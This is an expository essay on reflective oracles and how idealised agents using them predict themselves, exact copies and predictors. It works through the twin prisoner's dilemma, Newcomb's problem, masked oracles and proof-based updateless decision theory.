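# How agents with reflective oracles predict their own actions, their copies and their successors

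## How an agent can ask what it will do itself

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that consult the same device while they run. No ordinary program could reproduce its answers, so nobody will ever build one. It is an idealisation that removes the usual limits on computing power but keeps the puzzles that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about. An agent with a reflective oracle can ask what it will do itself, what an exact copy of it will do, or what a program it is considering building would do. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device to give game theory a foundation in which the players are ordinary programs inside the world and need not be specially listed as players.

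Running a program shows what it will do, but two programs cannot predict each other this way. If program A simulates program B, the simulated B simulates A in turn, and so on without end, so neither program ever chooses an action.

A method that reads a program's source code and predicts its output without running it also fails, but for a different reason. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can have access to its own source code. Anyone could therefore write a program that runs the predictor on its own source code, then outputs 0 if the prediction is 1 and 1 if the prediction is 0, which makes any definite prediction false.

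The same problem arises in ordinary games, not just with programs written to be contrary. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails; the first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other correctly. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts that and plays tails too, contradicting the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that the first plays tails leads to a similar contradiction. Giving both players a halting oracle, which tells a program whether any ordinary program will finish, does not solve the problem. As Fallenstein and colleagues note, a player with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, an opponent that has one too.

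Game theory usually avoids this problem by letting players randomise. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads with probability 1/2, so neither can exploit the other. Reflective oracles apply the same idea to prediction.

### What makes an oracle reflective

An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can also flip a coin with any rational probability of heads and ask an oracle questions. Each question is, roughly, whether a given oracle machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle's reply, written O(M, p), is 1 for yes or 0 for no.

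Take for now only machines that are certain to halt and output 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every such M and every p:

- if P(M outputs 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if P(M outputs 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any odds whatever.

P(M outputs 1) is the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with this same oracle, so the oracle's answers affect the behaviour they describe. The two conditions therefore test all the answers together and don't provide a way to work them out one at a time. To apply the test, we propose an answer (or odds for an answer) to every possible question, run all the programs with those answers, and check whether the answers are still true. A collection that passes is a consistent set of answers, or in mathematical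 terms a fixed point.

The contrary program from earlier becomes the machine M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). It asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the reply. Let r be the probability that the oracle replies 1. M outputs 1 exactly when the reply is 0, which happens with probability 1 − r. There are three cases.

- If r is less than 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then reply 1 with certainty, so r would have to be 1, which it isn't.
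- If r is more than 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then reply 0 with certainty, so r would have to be 0, which it isn't.
- If r is exactly 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle is free to randomise on this question, and a fair coin flip is one of the permitted ways.

So the coin flip is the only consistent answer. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this holds for every reflective oracle, however it behaves on other questions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among agents that model themselves as part of the world, analyzes the same machine and reaches the same conclusion.

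Either reply from the oracle is true if M outputs 1 exactly half the time, because a reply of 1 means that the probability of this output is at least 1/2 and a reply of 0 means that it is at most 1/2. M can do the opposite of the reply it receives without making that reply false, since the reply is about the probability of M's output, not the output itself. The same reasoning applies to other thresholds. If M uses 0.7 instead, the oracle must reply 1 with probability 0.3, so that M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, exactly the threshold.

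A machine that does what the oracle predicts has the opposite problem. Let N = O(N, 1/2), so that N makes the same query about itself and outputs the reply. If the oracle always replies 1, N always outputs 1, and the reply is true. The same holds for 0. A fair coin flip also satisfies the conditions, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which of the three answers it gives. One reflective oracle may always reply 1 and another always 0, and a program consulting either would get correct predictions.

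A reflective oracle must satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, including programs that refer to one another, and not just for the contrary machine. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, using a fixed-point theorem of the kind economists use to prove that equilibria exist. Leike and colleagues later showed that a computer can approximate the answers of one such oracle better and better, though it can never determine how close it has come.

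Each reply is a single bit, but a program can learn another program's odds as precisely as it wants by asking several questions. It asks about the threshold 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the reply, and keeps halving the interval. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024. If a threshold equals the true value, the reply may be random, but the search still converges because later questions close in on the value from whichever side the search has taken. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this search as a basic tool. The search avoids the endless simulation because it never runs the program it asks about.

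### Separate calls are separate draws

The 2015 definition assumes that the oracle randomises afresh on each call, so separate calls are independent even when they concern the same machine and the same threshold. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) keeps this assumption. A list of probabilities, one for each question, therefore fully describes an oracle's behaviour.

Two instances of the contrary machine running in different rooms are exact copies, because they run the same program and ask the same oracle the same question. But the oracle flips a separate coin for each, so they output (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) with probability 1/4 each and disagree half the time. If the oracle instead stored one result for each question and repeated it, the two would always agree.

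Exact copies can disagree only when the oracle randomises its answer. If a question has a definite answer, every copy that asks gets the same reply. Exact copies always have the same probability of taking an action, but they are certain to take the same action only when that probability is 0 or 1.

### Programs that may never halt

So far, every program was certain to finish. Many programs are not, and no general method can tell which ones run forever. If a program M might not finish, P(M outputs 1) and P(M outputs 0) may add up to less than 1, so the question "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" needs a more careful rule.

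Kusum gives the rule in its current form. For each machine M there is a number q with

P(M outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0),

and the oracle replies 1 whenever p is below q, replies 0 whenever p is above q, and may randomise when p equals q. For a machine that always halts with 0 or 1, the two ends of the range coincide, q is simply the probability of outputting 1, and the earlier conditions return unchanged.

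Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Then q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle must reply 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. For thresholds in between, the reply depends on the oracle's value of q. Setting q to 0.3 assigns the 0.2 probability of running forever entirely to output 0, setting it to 0.5 assigns it entirely to output 1, and setting it to 0.4 splits it evenly. For a program that always loops, q can be any number from 0 to 1.

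Leike and colleagues use an even looser definition. It lets the oracle randomise on any threshold inside the gap, with odds that can vary between thresholds, so it does not require a single dividing point q. Wyeth and colleagues returned to the stricter version, partly because the loose one is hard to extend to programs with more than two possible outputs.

Fallenstein's forum post *Multibit reflective oracles* explains why the oracle can't report that M may run forever. If oracle machines could find out whether an oracle machine loops, someone could write one that checks whether it will loop itself, then loops exactly when the answer is no. This is the same contradiction as in the halting problem. Filling in the missing probability avoids it, because the oracle then never reveals whether a program finishes.

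*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects that the filled-in probabilities are arbitrary and unrelated to how simple or plausible a program is. This matters for an agent that spreads its beliefs over all oracle machines, because some of those machines loop forever and the oracle's arbitrary choices then affect the agent's predictions. The agent in the next few paragraphs avoids this problem because its own program and its model of the world always halt.

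### An agent that asks one question

Fallenstein and colleagues build their agent in a few steps. It has two possible actions, 0 and 1.

The world program W is an oracle machine that simulates the agent's surroundings and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is unsure what the world is like, W first draws one of the agent's hypotheses at random, with the probabilities the agent assigns to them, and then runs it. W also contains the agent's program, A.

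W_A(a) is the world W with the agent's decision replaced by a given action a. If the agent is a robot, W_A(1) describes what would happen if someone overwrote the output signal of its decision-making component with a 1 and let everything else run as before. In the paper, W must equal W_A(A), which means that substituting the agent's actual action gives back the actual world.

If the agent always takes action 0, that requirement ties W_A(0) to the real world but does not restrict W_A(1). In this construction, the designer specifies what would have happened under action 1 by supplying W_A as part of the agent's model. The decision to overwrite only the agent's own output is an assumption about what "if I did otherwise" means, and it does not come from the oracle.

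The agent also has a utility function u, which gives every outcome a rational number between 0 and 1. It should take the action with the higher expected utility. It can't simply run W_A(0) and W_A(1) many times and average the results, because the world may contain other agents of the same type, who would be running simulations of their own. So the comparison has to take the form of a question that the oracle can answer. The device for this is a comparison machine:

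E = flip( (u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1) / 2 )

Here flip(z) outputs 1 with probability z and 0 otherwise. The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving gives a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. A difference of zero becomes 1/2. E therefore outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and with probability less than 1/2 exactly when action 0 does.

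The agent itself is then very short:

A = O(E, 1/2)

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 more than half the time, and takes the action whose number the oracle replies with. If one action is better, a reflective oracle must reply with that action's number. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and either action is fine.

Since A makes a single oracle call and stops, it always halts, so other agents' world programs can safely include it. When the world contains other agents, these references can be circular. E refers to W_A, which may refer to another agent, whose comparison machine may refer back to A, which calls the oracle on E. But no program in the circle has to wait for a simulation of another to finish. The oracle's answers only have to be consistent with one another, and the existence theorem guarantees that some set of answers is.

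The paper's own example is a world that pays $20 if the agent takes action 0 and $15 if it takes action 1. To bring the payoffs between 0 and 1, divide by 20, so that $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75. Then

P(E outputs 1) = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

The probability is 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the oracle must reply 0. The agent takes action 0 and gets $20. On a different scale, with $20 worth 1 and $15 worth 0, the probability would be 0 and the oracle would still reply 0.

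W represents the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.3 to the two payments being swapped. The expected utility of action 0 is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, and that of action 1 is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.825. The comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 0.45. This is closer to 1/2 than before, but the oracle must still reply 0 with certainty, so the agent still always takes action 0. Its action can be random only if it gives the swap probability 1/2, which makes the two expected utilities equal.

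An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on. The same construction works when the world contains other agents of the same kind. The agents then play a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could gain by changing only its own action.

### Causal and evidential choice, and a game against a copy

The agent above is a causal agent, meaning that it compares its actions by changing its own output and holding everything else fixed. Causal decision theory lets the probabilities of outcomes depend on an action only through what the action causes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An evidential agent compares actions by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken each one, whether or not the action caused the outcome. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's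 Problem*, asks whether one should act only for the sake of what one might bring about, or whether a strong correlation between the act and something desirable is reason enough. The two methods usually agree, because most of what an agent can learn about the future from its action is what the action will cause. They can give different answers when an action is a sign of something it has no influence over, such as what a copy of the agent is doing in another room.

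The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Defecting is action 1 and cooperating is action 0. A player who takes action x against an opponent who takes action y receives x − 10y, so defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 10.

| | Other cooperates (y = 0) | Other defects (y = 1) |
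|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates (x = 0)** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player defects (x = 1)** | 1 | −9 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the ordering these numbers have: defecting alone is best (1), followed by mutual cooperation (0), mutual defection (−9) and cooperating alone (−10). A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get −9 each while two cooperators get 0.

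In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the opponent is an exact copy of the player. The world program calls the oracle twice with the same comparison machine E, setting x = O(E, 1/2) for the player and y = O(E, 1/2) for its twin. The payoffs must again lie between 0 and 1 for use inside E, so we add 10 and divide by 11, which turns 0, −10, 1 and −9 into 10/11, 0, 1 and 1/11.

If the oracle gives a definite reply to this question, both twins get that reply, so only the payoffs 0 and −9 can occur. The payoffs 1 and −10 occur only if the twins act differently, which can happen only if the oracle randomises and the two draws differ. An agent that treats its own move as a sure sign of its twin's compares 0 with −9 and prefers to cooperate. A causal agent holds its twin's move y fixed while it varies its own move x, so it compares 0 with 1, or −10 with −9.

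## Why a causal agent defects against its exact copy

Defecting comes out ahead by the same amount in both comparisons, and this is enough to determine the oracle's reply. Let r be the probability that the oracle replies 1 when a program asks about E, so that the twin defects with probability r. In the rescaled payoffs, defecting has an expected value of

(1 − 10r + 10) / 11 = (11 − 10r) / 11,

and cooperating has an expected value of (10 − 10r) / 11. The difference is 1/11. The twin's behaviour appears in both expressions and cancels, so the difference is the same whether the twin always defects, never defects or flips a coin. The comparison machine then gives

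P(E outputs 1) = (1/11 + 1) / 2 = 6/11.

Since 6/11 is more than 1/2, the oracle must return 1 with certainty. Both twins defect and get −9 each, although both would have got 0 by cooperating.

The twins would defect under any reflective oracle. If an oracle always replied 0 to this question, both twins would cooperate, but E would still output 1 with probability 6/11, so the reply would be false. The value of r also cannot be strictly between 0 and 1, because the oracle may randomise only when E outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Every reflective oracle therefore has r = 1, whatever it replies to other questions.

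The twins would still defect if defection did more harm. If a defector gained 1 and took 1,000 from the other player, E would output 1 with probability 501/1001, which is still above 1/2. Although the twins run the same program, each cares only about its own payoff, and the harm from its defection falls on the other. If each twin instead cared about the sum of the two payoffs, which is −9(x + y), defecting would lower its utility by 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. E would then output 1 with probability 1/4, and both twins would cooperate.

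Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any game among agents of this kind, the players' probabilities of taking action 1 form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions (E_i, 1/2). Here E_i is player i's comparison machine, which overwrites that player's action while the others consult the oracle as usual. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so both players defect. Exact copies share one comparison machine, so they can only play equilibria in which both have the same probability of each action.

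Fallenstein knew about the result before the paper appeared. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) described a forerunner of the reflective oracle, and a reader asked whether it would lead to mutual defection in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein replied that it would, since the agents play Nash equilibria, but was "not advocating this as a desirable feature".

Agents that have to learn what game they are in reach similar outcomes. Wyeth and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria in unknown computable environments with several agents. Such an agent acts for a while on one hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, then draws again. In a repeated game, these equilibria can include cooperation because players can punish a defection later, which they can't do in a single round against a copy.

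### Games of differing and matching

In the prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent gains the same amount by defecting whether its copy cooperates or defects, so the copy's behaviour doesn't affect its comparison of the two actions. In games where the gain depends on the copy's action, the agent has to take the copy's behaviour into account.

Suppose each twin scores 1 if they act differently and 0 if they act the same. Action 1 scores when the twin takes action 0, which has probability 1 − r, and action 0 scores with probability r. So

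P(E outputs 1) = ((1 − r) − r + 1) / 2 = 1 − r.

E now behaves like the contrary machine, so the only consistent value of r is 1/2. The twins differ half the time, so their expected score is 1/2. No other shared probability gives a higher score when the draws are independent, because the chance of differing is 2r(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1/2.

Being exact copies puts the agents at a disadvantage here. Two agents with equivalent programs but different source code could have different comparison machines, and a reflective oracle could return 1 for one machine and 0 for the other. Both answers would be correct, because action 1 is better against an opponent that always takes action 0, and action 0 is better against one that always takes action 1. These agents would score 1 every time. Exact copies can't do this because they both query the oracle about the same machine.

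If the twins instead score 1 for acting the same, action 1 scores with probability r and action 0 with probability 1 − r, so

P(E outputs 1) = (r − (1 − r) + 1) / 2 = r.

E now does what the oracle predicts. Only r = 0, 1/2 and 1 are consistent. With r = 0.3, for example, E would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle would have to reply 0 with certainty. The twins always score 1 if r is 0 or 1, but only half the time if r is 1/2, because their draws are separate.

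The agent does not control which of the three values holds. It asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer. In the 2014 exchange, Fallenstein said that the choice among equilibria "gets outsourced to the oracle". Later proposals are attempts to select an oracle that gives the players a good equilibrium.

In both of these games the twins always get equal scores. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that in games with a common payoff, a strategy shared by all the players is a Nash equilibrium if they cannot raise the payoff by all shifting their probabilities slightly in the same way. If it were not an equilibrium, one player could gain by switching to some action alone. The players would then also gain by all moving a little probability to that action, because for a small enough shift the chance that two of them switch at once hardly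 matters.

So for exact copies with a common payoff, the best shared probability is always one of the consistent values. The oracle may still return a worse one. In the matching game, r = 1/2 is an equilibrium even though it gives the lowest expected score of any shared probability. The prisoner's dilemma has no common payoff, so the theorem doesn't apply. A shared probability r of defecting gives each twin r − 10r = −9r on average. This is highest at r = 0, which is not an equilibrium.

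### If the oracle repeated its answers

All these results assume that the oracle randomises afresh on every call. Taylor and Fallenstein disagreed about this while developing the idea on a forum. *Probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria*, a short post announcing a draft of their joint paper, describes Taylor's earlier suggestion to treat the oracle as a game with one player for each question (M, p). Each player's action is the oracle's answer to its question. Action 0 has payoff p, and action 1 has a payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. A player that maximises its payoff therefore gives exactly the answers that a reflective oracle must give, and may randomise when the two payoffs are equal. But a player takes only one action in each play of the game, so Taylor wanted the oracle to repeat its answer when a program asked the same question again.

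Fallenstein objected that if the oracle repeated its answers, a player could cheat at Matching Pennies. Suppose one player asks the oracle which side of the coin is better and shows that side. The opponent could ask the same question, learn which side the first player will show, and win every round. The first player's method would no longer be optimal, even though its comparison machine still rated heads and tails as equally good. Taylor replied that answers needed to repeat only within one run of a program, so two players running different programs could still get different answers.

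The 2015 paper made all oracle calls independent. To keep the link with games, Fallenstein and colleagues added players called copy players to represent repeated calls about the same question. Each copy player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player, with payoffs that force its probabilities to equal those of the player it copies, but its action is drawn separately.

Suppose the oracle instead drew one reply to each question, stored it and gave it to both twins, while the conditions on r stayed the same. The twins would then always act alike. The table compares the two arrangements.

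| Game | Consistent values of r | Expected payoff with separate draws | Expected payoff with a shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Score 1 for differing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Score 1 for matching | 0, 1/2 or 1 | 1, 1/2 or 1 | 1 in every case |

Sharing the reply makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because the reply was already certain. It helps in the matching game if r is 1/2. In the differing game, the twins now always act alike and score 0. The agent's comparison still gives each action an expected score of 1/2, because E uses the twin's overall odds and doesn't account for the twin getting the same reply.

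The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes how participants in a May 2015 workshop at Stanford ran into this limitation when they tried to define oracles with correlated answers. They were looking for correlated equilibria, in which a shared random draw gives each player a recommendation, and no player gains by disobeying it, given what it reveals about the others' recommendations. Their oracle did not produce these equilibria because the agents still ignored any correlation between their own actions and those of other players.

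Another forum post, *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, gets exactly the correlated equilibria by imposing the stricter condition that each answer must be correct given that the oracle has given it. But the construction forbids any question whose correct answer depends on the oracle's answer to that same question, and an agent facing its exact copy asks a question of this kind.

The post forbids such questions, and applying the stricter condition to the twins anyway shows why. In the differing game, a reply of 1 means that the twin will also take action 1, so action 0 would have been better and the reply is wrong. A reply of 0 is wrong for the same reason, so no consistent set of answers exists. In the matching game, both replies are correct, so r can take any value, including 0.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reply of 0 means that the twin will cooperate. Defecting would then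 yield a utility of 1 instead of 0, so the reply is wrong, and mutual defection is the only consistent outcome. Twins whose actions are tied together still defect if each judges its own action with the other's held fixed.

### Whether the agent ignores what it knows

The usual defence of defection is that the agent's action does not cause its copy's action. The twins are in separate rooms, and nothing one does affects the other. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce among the decision theorists who consider it rational to defect against a perfect copy in a single game. The oracle strengthens this defence in one respect, because the agent can ask what its twin will do instead of guessing, and learn that the twin is certain to defect. Cooperating would then bring the agent −10 instead of −9.

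Critics object that the agent knows its opponent runs the same program but doesn't use that knowledge. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that an agent that imagines itself cooperating while its twin defects "is not imagining a genuine possibility". The objection applies well to the oracle agent, because its model W_A(0) describes two instances of one program that make the same oracle query and act differently. This can't happen in an actual run, since the oracle's answer to that query is certain.

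The agent does use some of what it knows about its copy. The twin's probability r enters every comparison and determines the outcome of the differing and matching games. But the agent does not take into account that r would be different if its own program chose differently.

A causal agent defects even if it treats its own action as evidence about its twin. Fallenstein and colleagues liken their reflection conditions to a test described by Joyce and Gibbard, called self-ratification. An action passes if it is still causally best after the agent updates its beliefs on learning that it will take that action. An agent that learns it will cooperate can infer that its twin will too, but it would then get 1 by defecting instead of 0, so cooperation fails. If it learns that it will defect, it expects its twin to defect, and switching would lower its payoff from −9 to −10, so defection passes. An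 evidential agent cooperates because it doesn't ask what it would gain by switching while its twin's action stayed the same.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that the agent instead ask which output of its decision procedure causes the best outcome. Both twins run that procedure, so its output determines both actions, and cooperating is better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz identifies the standard behind this proposal, which is that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good it is for the agent. A defender of causal decision theory can agree that cooperating twins do better and still reject the standard. The defender asks which action is best for an agent whose choice has no effect on what its twin does.

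The case against defection is stronger when someone is choosing which program to write. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that someone writing a program to play against a perfect copy of itself should not make it a causal agent. It gives the same advice for an opponent that takes the same action as the player 90% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. With the payoffs used here, cooperating against such an opponent would yield an average of −1, while defecting would yield −8.

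The designer of an oracle agent supplies W_A, the model of what each action would lead to, and so must choose whether the twin's action stays fixed when the agent imagines taking the other action. The requirement that W equal W_A(A) does not by itself keep it fixed. Fallenstein and colleagues add that assumption when they extend their agent to games, by overwriting one player's action and leaving the other players' oracle calls unchanged. A masked oracle could instead change the answer to the agent's query wherever a program makes it, including when the twin does.

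## Treating one's choice as fixing the oracle's answer

In early 2015, soon after *probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria*, Taylor proposed an agent that reasons with masked oracles. The agent was meant to be updateless, which means following a decision theory due to Wei Dai. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* explains that such an agent doesn't revise its beliefs based on its observations before it chooses. It takes the action, or the mix of actions, with the highest expected utility under those unrevised beliefs. Wei Dai treats the action as the output of a subroutine that the world may run in several places, and the agent chooses as if it determined the output in all of them. A player in the twin prisoner's dilemma has observed nothing, so only this last feature affects its choice.

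### How masking works

A masked oracle replies 1 to the agent's question, (E, 1/2), with some chosen probability q, and answers every other question exactly as the original oracle O does. Call it Mask(q). Taylor's comparison machine runs the whole world program W once with Mask(1) and once with Mask(0):

E = flip( (u(W with Mask(1)) − u(W with Mask(0)) + 1) / 2 )

The agent itself is still A = O(E, 1/2).

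E can do this without special powers because it has access to its own source code. It runs W, answers any calls about (E, 1/2) itself, and passes all other calls on to O.

The causal agent's comparison machine overwrote one player's action, so a designer had to specify which part of the world was the agent. Masking makes this unnecessary because every program in the world that sends the agent's query to the oracle gets the same answer, whether that program is the agent, a copy or a predictor.

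In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players ask about (E, 1/2). With Mask(1) both defect and the agent gets −9, and with Mask(0) both cooperate and it gets 0. On the scale from 0 to 1, these payoffs are 1/11 and 10/11, so

P(E outputs 1) = (1/11 − 10/11 + 1) / 2 = 1/11.

This is below 1/2, so the oracle must return 0, and both twins cooperate. The causal agent's machine gave 6/11 for the same game. The twin's actual odds of defecting don't appear in the new calculation because the mask replaces both players' calls.

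### Newcomb's problem as two calls to an oracle

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) traces Newcomb's problem to Nozick in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and a second box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

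Let action 1 be taking both boxes and action 0 be taking only the closed one. The agent's action is x = O(E, 1/2) and the prediction is y = O(E, 1/2), a second call to the same question. The agent receives

1,000x + 1,000,000(1 − y).

With Mask(1), the agent takes both boxes and the predictor expects it to, so it gets $1,000. With Mask(0), it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The payoffs range from $0 to $1,001,000, so E outputs 1 with probability (1/1001 − 1000/1001 + 1)/2 = 1/1001. The oracle must reply 0, and the agent takes one box. A causal agent would take both boxes, because that adds $1,000 whatever the prediction is, and would find the closed box empty.

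The two problems have nearly the same form. The payoff in Newcomb's problem equals 1,000(x − 1,000y) + 1,000,000. Changing the unit or adding a constant doesn't affect which action is better, so the agent faces the same choice as in a twin prisoner's dilemma where defecting adds 1 to its own payoff and subtracts 1,000 from the other player's. Unlike the predictor, which only makes a prediction, the twin has a payoff of its own.

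Masking does not improve the agent's choices in every game. In the game where twins score 1 for acting differently, either mask makes them act the same and score 0, so E outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may randomise with any odds. The twins' expected score can therefore be as low as 0, while causal twins get 1/2. In the matching game, both masks give a score of 1, so the oracle may again use any odds, and the twins may do no better than if they flipped separate coins.

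This happens because E compares only two definite replies. An updateless agent that can choose a mix of actions would also consider Mask(1/2), which scores 1/2 in the differing game. Taylor's definition of a masked oracle allows any q, but the comparison machine uses only 0 and 1.

### Programs that the mask doesn't reach

Taylor pointed out that the agent stops cooperating if its opponent runs a slightly different but logically equivalent program. Suppose E′ is E with an extra line that has no effect. The agent takes action x = O(E, 1/2) and its opponent takes y = O(E′, 1/2). The mask changes only the reply about E. If the oracle replies 1 about E′ with probability s, the agent expects 1 − 10s with Mask(1) and −10s with Mask(0). Defecting is better by 1 whatever s is, as it was for the causal agent, so E outputs 1 with probability 6/11 and the agent defects. E′ also outputs 1 with probability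 6/11, so the opponent defects too, and each gets −9.

Even the threshold matters. If the twin asks about (E, 0.49) while the agent asks about (E, 1/2), the mask does not apply to the twin's question. E again outputs 1 with probability 6/11, which is above both thresholds, and both players defect.

A similar failure occurs in Newcomb's problem when the predictor asks the oracle about the agent's program instead of the agent's question. The prediction is now y = O(A, 1/2), the oracle's reply about whether A takes both boxes more than half the time. This predicts A well, but the mask doesn't affect questions about A, so the prediction is the same in both runs of the world. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more than taking one, so E outputs 1 with probability 501/1001 and A always takes both boxes. The oracle must then reply 1 about A, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty and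 the agent gets $1,000.

If the predictor ran A instead of querying the oracle about it, the agent would take one box. While running, A would query the oracle about (E, 1/2), and the mask would supply the answer. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the predictor makes its prediction, even though the prediction is always correct.

Both failures occur because a masked oracle need not be reflective. In the indirect version of Newcomb's problem, A always outputs 0 in the run with Mask(0). A reflective oracle would then have to reply 0 about A, but the masked oracle still replies 1, because that is O's reply in the actual world. Masking changes one answer without changing the other answers that depend on it. The masked agent avoids the causal agent's impossible scenario, in which exact copies act differently, but it imagines a world in which the oracle is wrong about A.

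### Why a reflective replacement may not exist

Taylor considered repairing this by replacing the mask with a second reflective oracle O′ that gives the required reply to the agent's question and otherwise stays as close to O as possible, but noted that such an oracle may not exist. For example, if a machine M always outputs 1, a reflective oracle can't reply 0 to (M, 1/2), and changing its other answers wouldn't help because M's output doesn't depend on them.

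The same obstacle arises for the agent's own question. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Taylor's machine E outputs 1 with probability 1/11 under every oracle, because it supplies all the relevant replies itself. No reflective oracle can therefore reply 1 to (E, 1/2). If the agent considered only reflective oracles, it would have none it could use to examine defecting.

Taylor suggested that it might be possible to build comparison machines for which a suitable O′ always exists, but was unsure how. Such a machine would have to output 1 at least half the time if the oracle returned 1 about it, and at most half the time if the oracle returned 0. Both answers would then be consistent, so some reflective oracles would return 1 and others 0. The agent could examine both actions, but its comparison would no longer determine which one it took.

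A theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues allows a weaker repair. For any set of questions, the answers outside the set can be held fixed while those inside it are chosen to satisfy the reflection conditions. One could therefore fix the reply to (E, 1/2) at 0 and let all the other answers adjust. A would then output 0, so the new oracle would have to reply 0 about A, and the indirect predictor would put the money in the box.

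This would not solve the problem of the equivalent program. E′ gets its output from its own comparison, not from the oracle's answer about E, so fixing that answer need not change the oracle's answer about E′. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable oracle exists. It doesn't select one when there are several, or give E a way to consult it.

### Choosing without knowing one's choice

Taylor compared the difficulty with one faced by agents that reason by proof. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which credits its basic idea partly to Vladimir Nesov, describes an agent that uses a halting oracle to find out what a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove. For each action, the agent looks for a proof that if it takes that action, its utility will be some number u. It then takes the action with the highest proven utility.

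A conditional statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose the system proves that the agent won't take one box. It can also prove that if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing. The agent might find this second proof and take both boxes because of it, which makes the "if" part false.

To prevent this, the agent first "plays chicken with the universe": if the system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it. A sound system proves only true statements, so it can't prove this about any action. The only utilities it can then prove in Newcomb's problem are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the agent takes one box. The same argument works for a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. A comment under the post adds that the agent still succeeds if someone rewrites the world program in a form that the system can prove equivalent; masking fails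 in such cases.

The method depends on the formal system being unable to prove what the agent will do, whereas an agent with a reflective oracle can ask the oracle. Taylor didn't know how well the method would work with oracles. A rule could make the agent take any action to which the oracle assigns a probability below some small number ε. Like the contrary machine, this rule would make a confident prediction false, so the agent would take every action with probability at least ε. But the twins' draws are separate, so a twin that learned its own draw had made it defect would learn nothing about the other's draw, and defecting would still look better by 1. A commenter on the halting-oracle post raised the same objection to a proposal for occasional random actions, which would work only if the copies' random choices were correlated.

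Christiano suggested that the agent instead reason about the oracle under logical uncertainty, assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. The agent would have axioms stating that the oracle is reflective, but it would not know the oracle's answers. It would calculate its expected utility conditional on each possible reply to its own question, 0 or 1, and choose the reply with the higher expected utility.

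This could fix both of the mask's failures. If the oracle's reply about E is 0, then A outputs 0, and the axioms imply that the oracle also replies 0 about A. An agent that knows that E and E′ are equivalent can also infer the reply about E′, unless the two machines output 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

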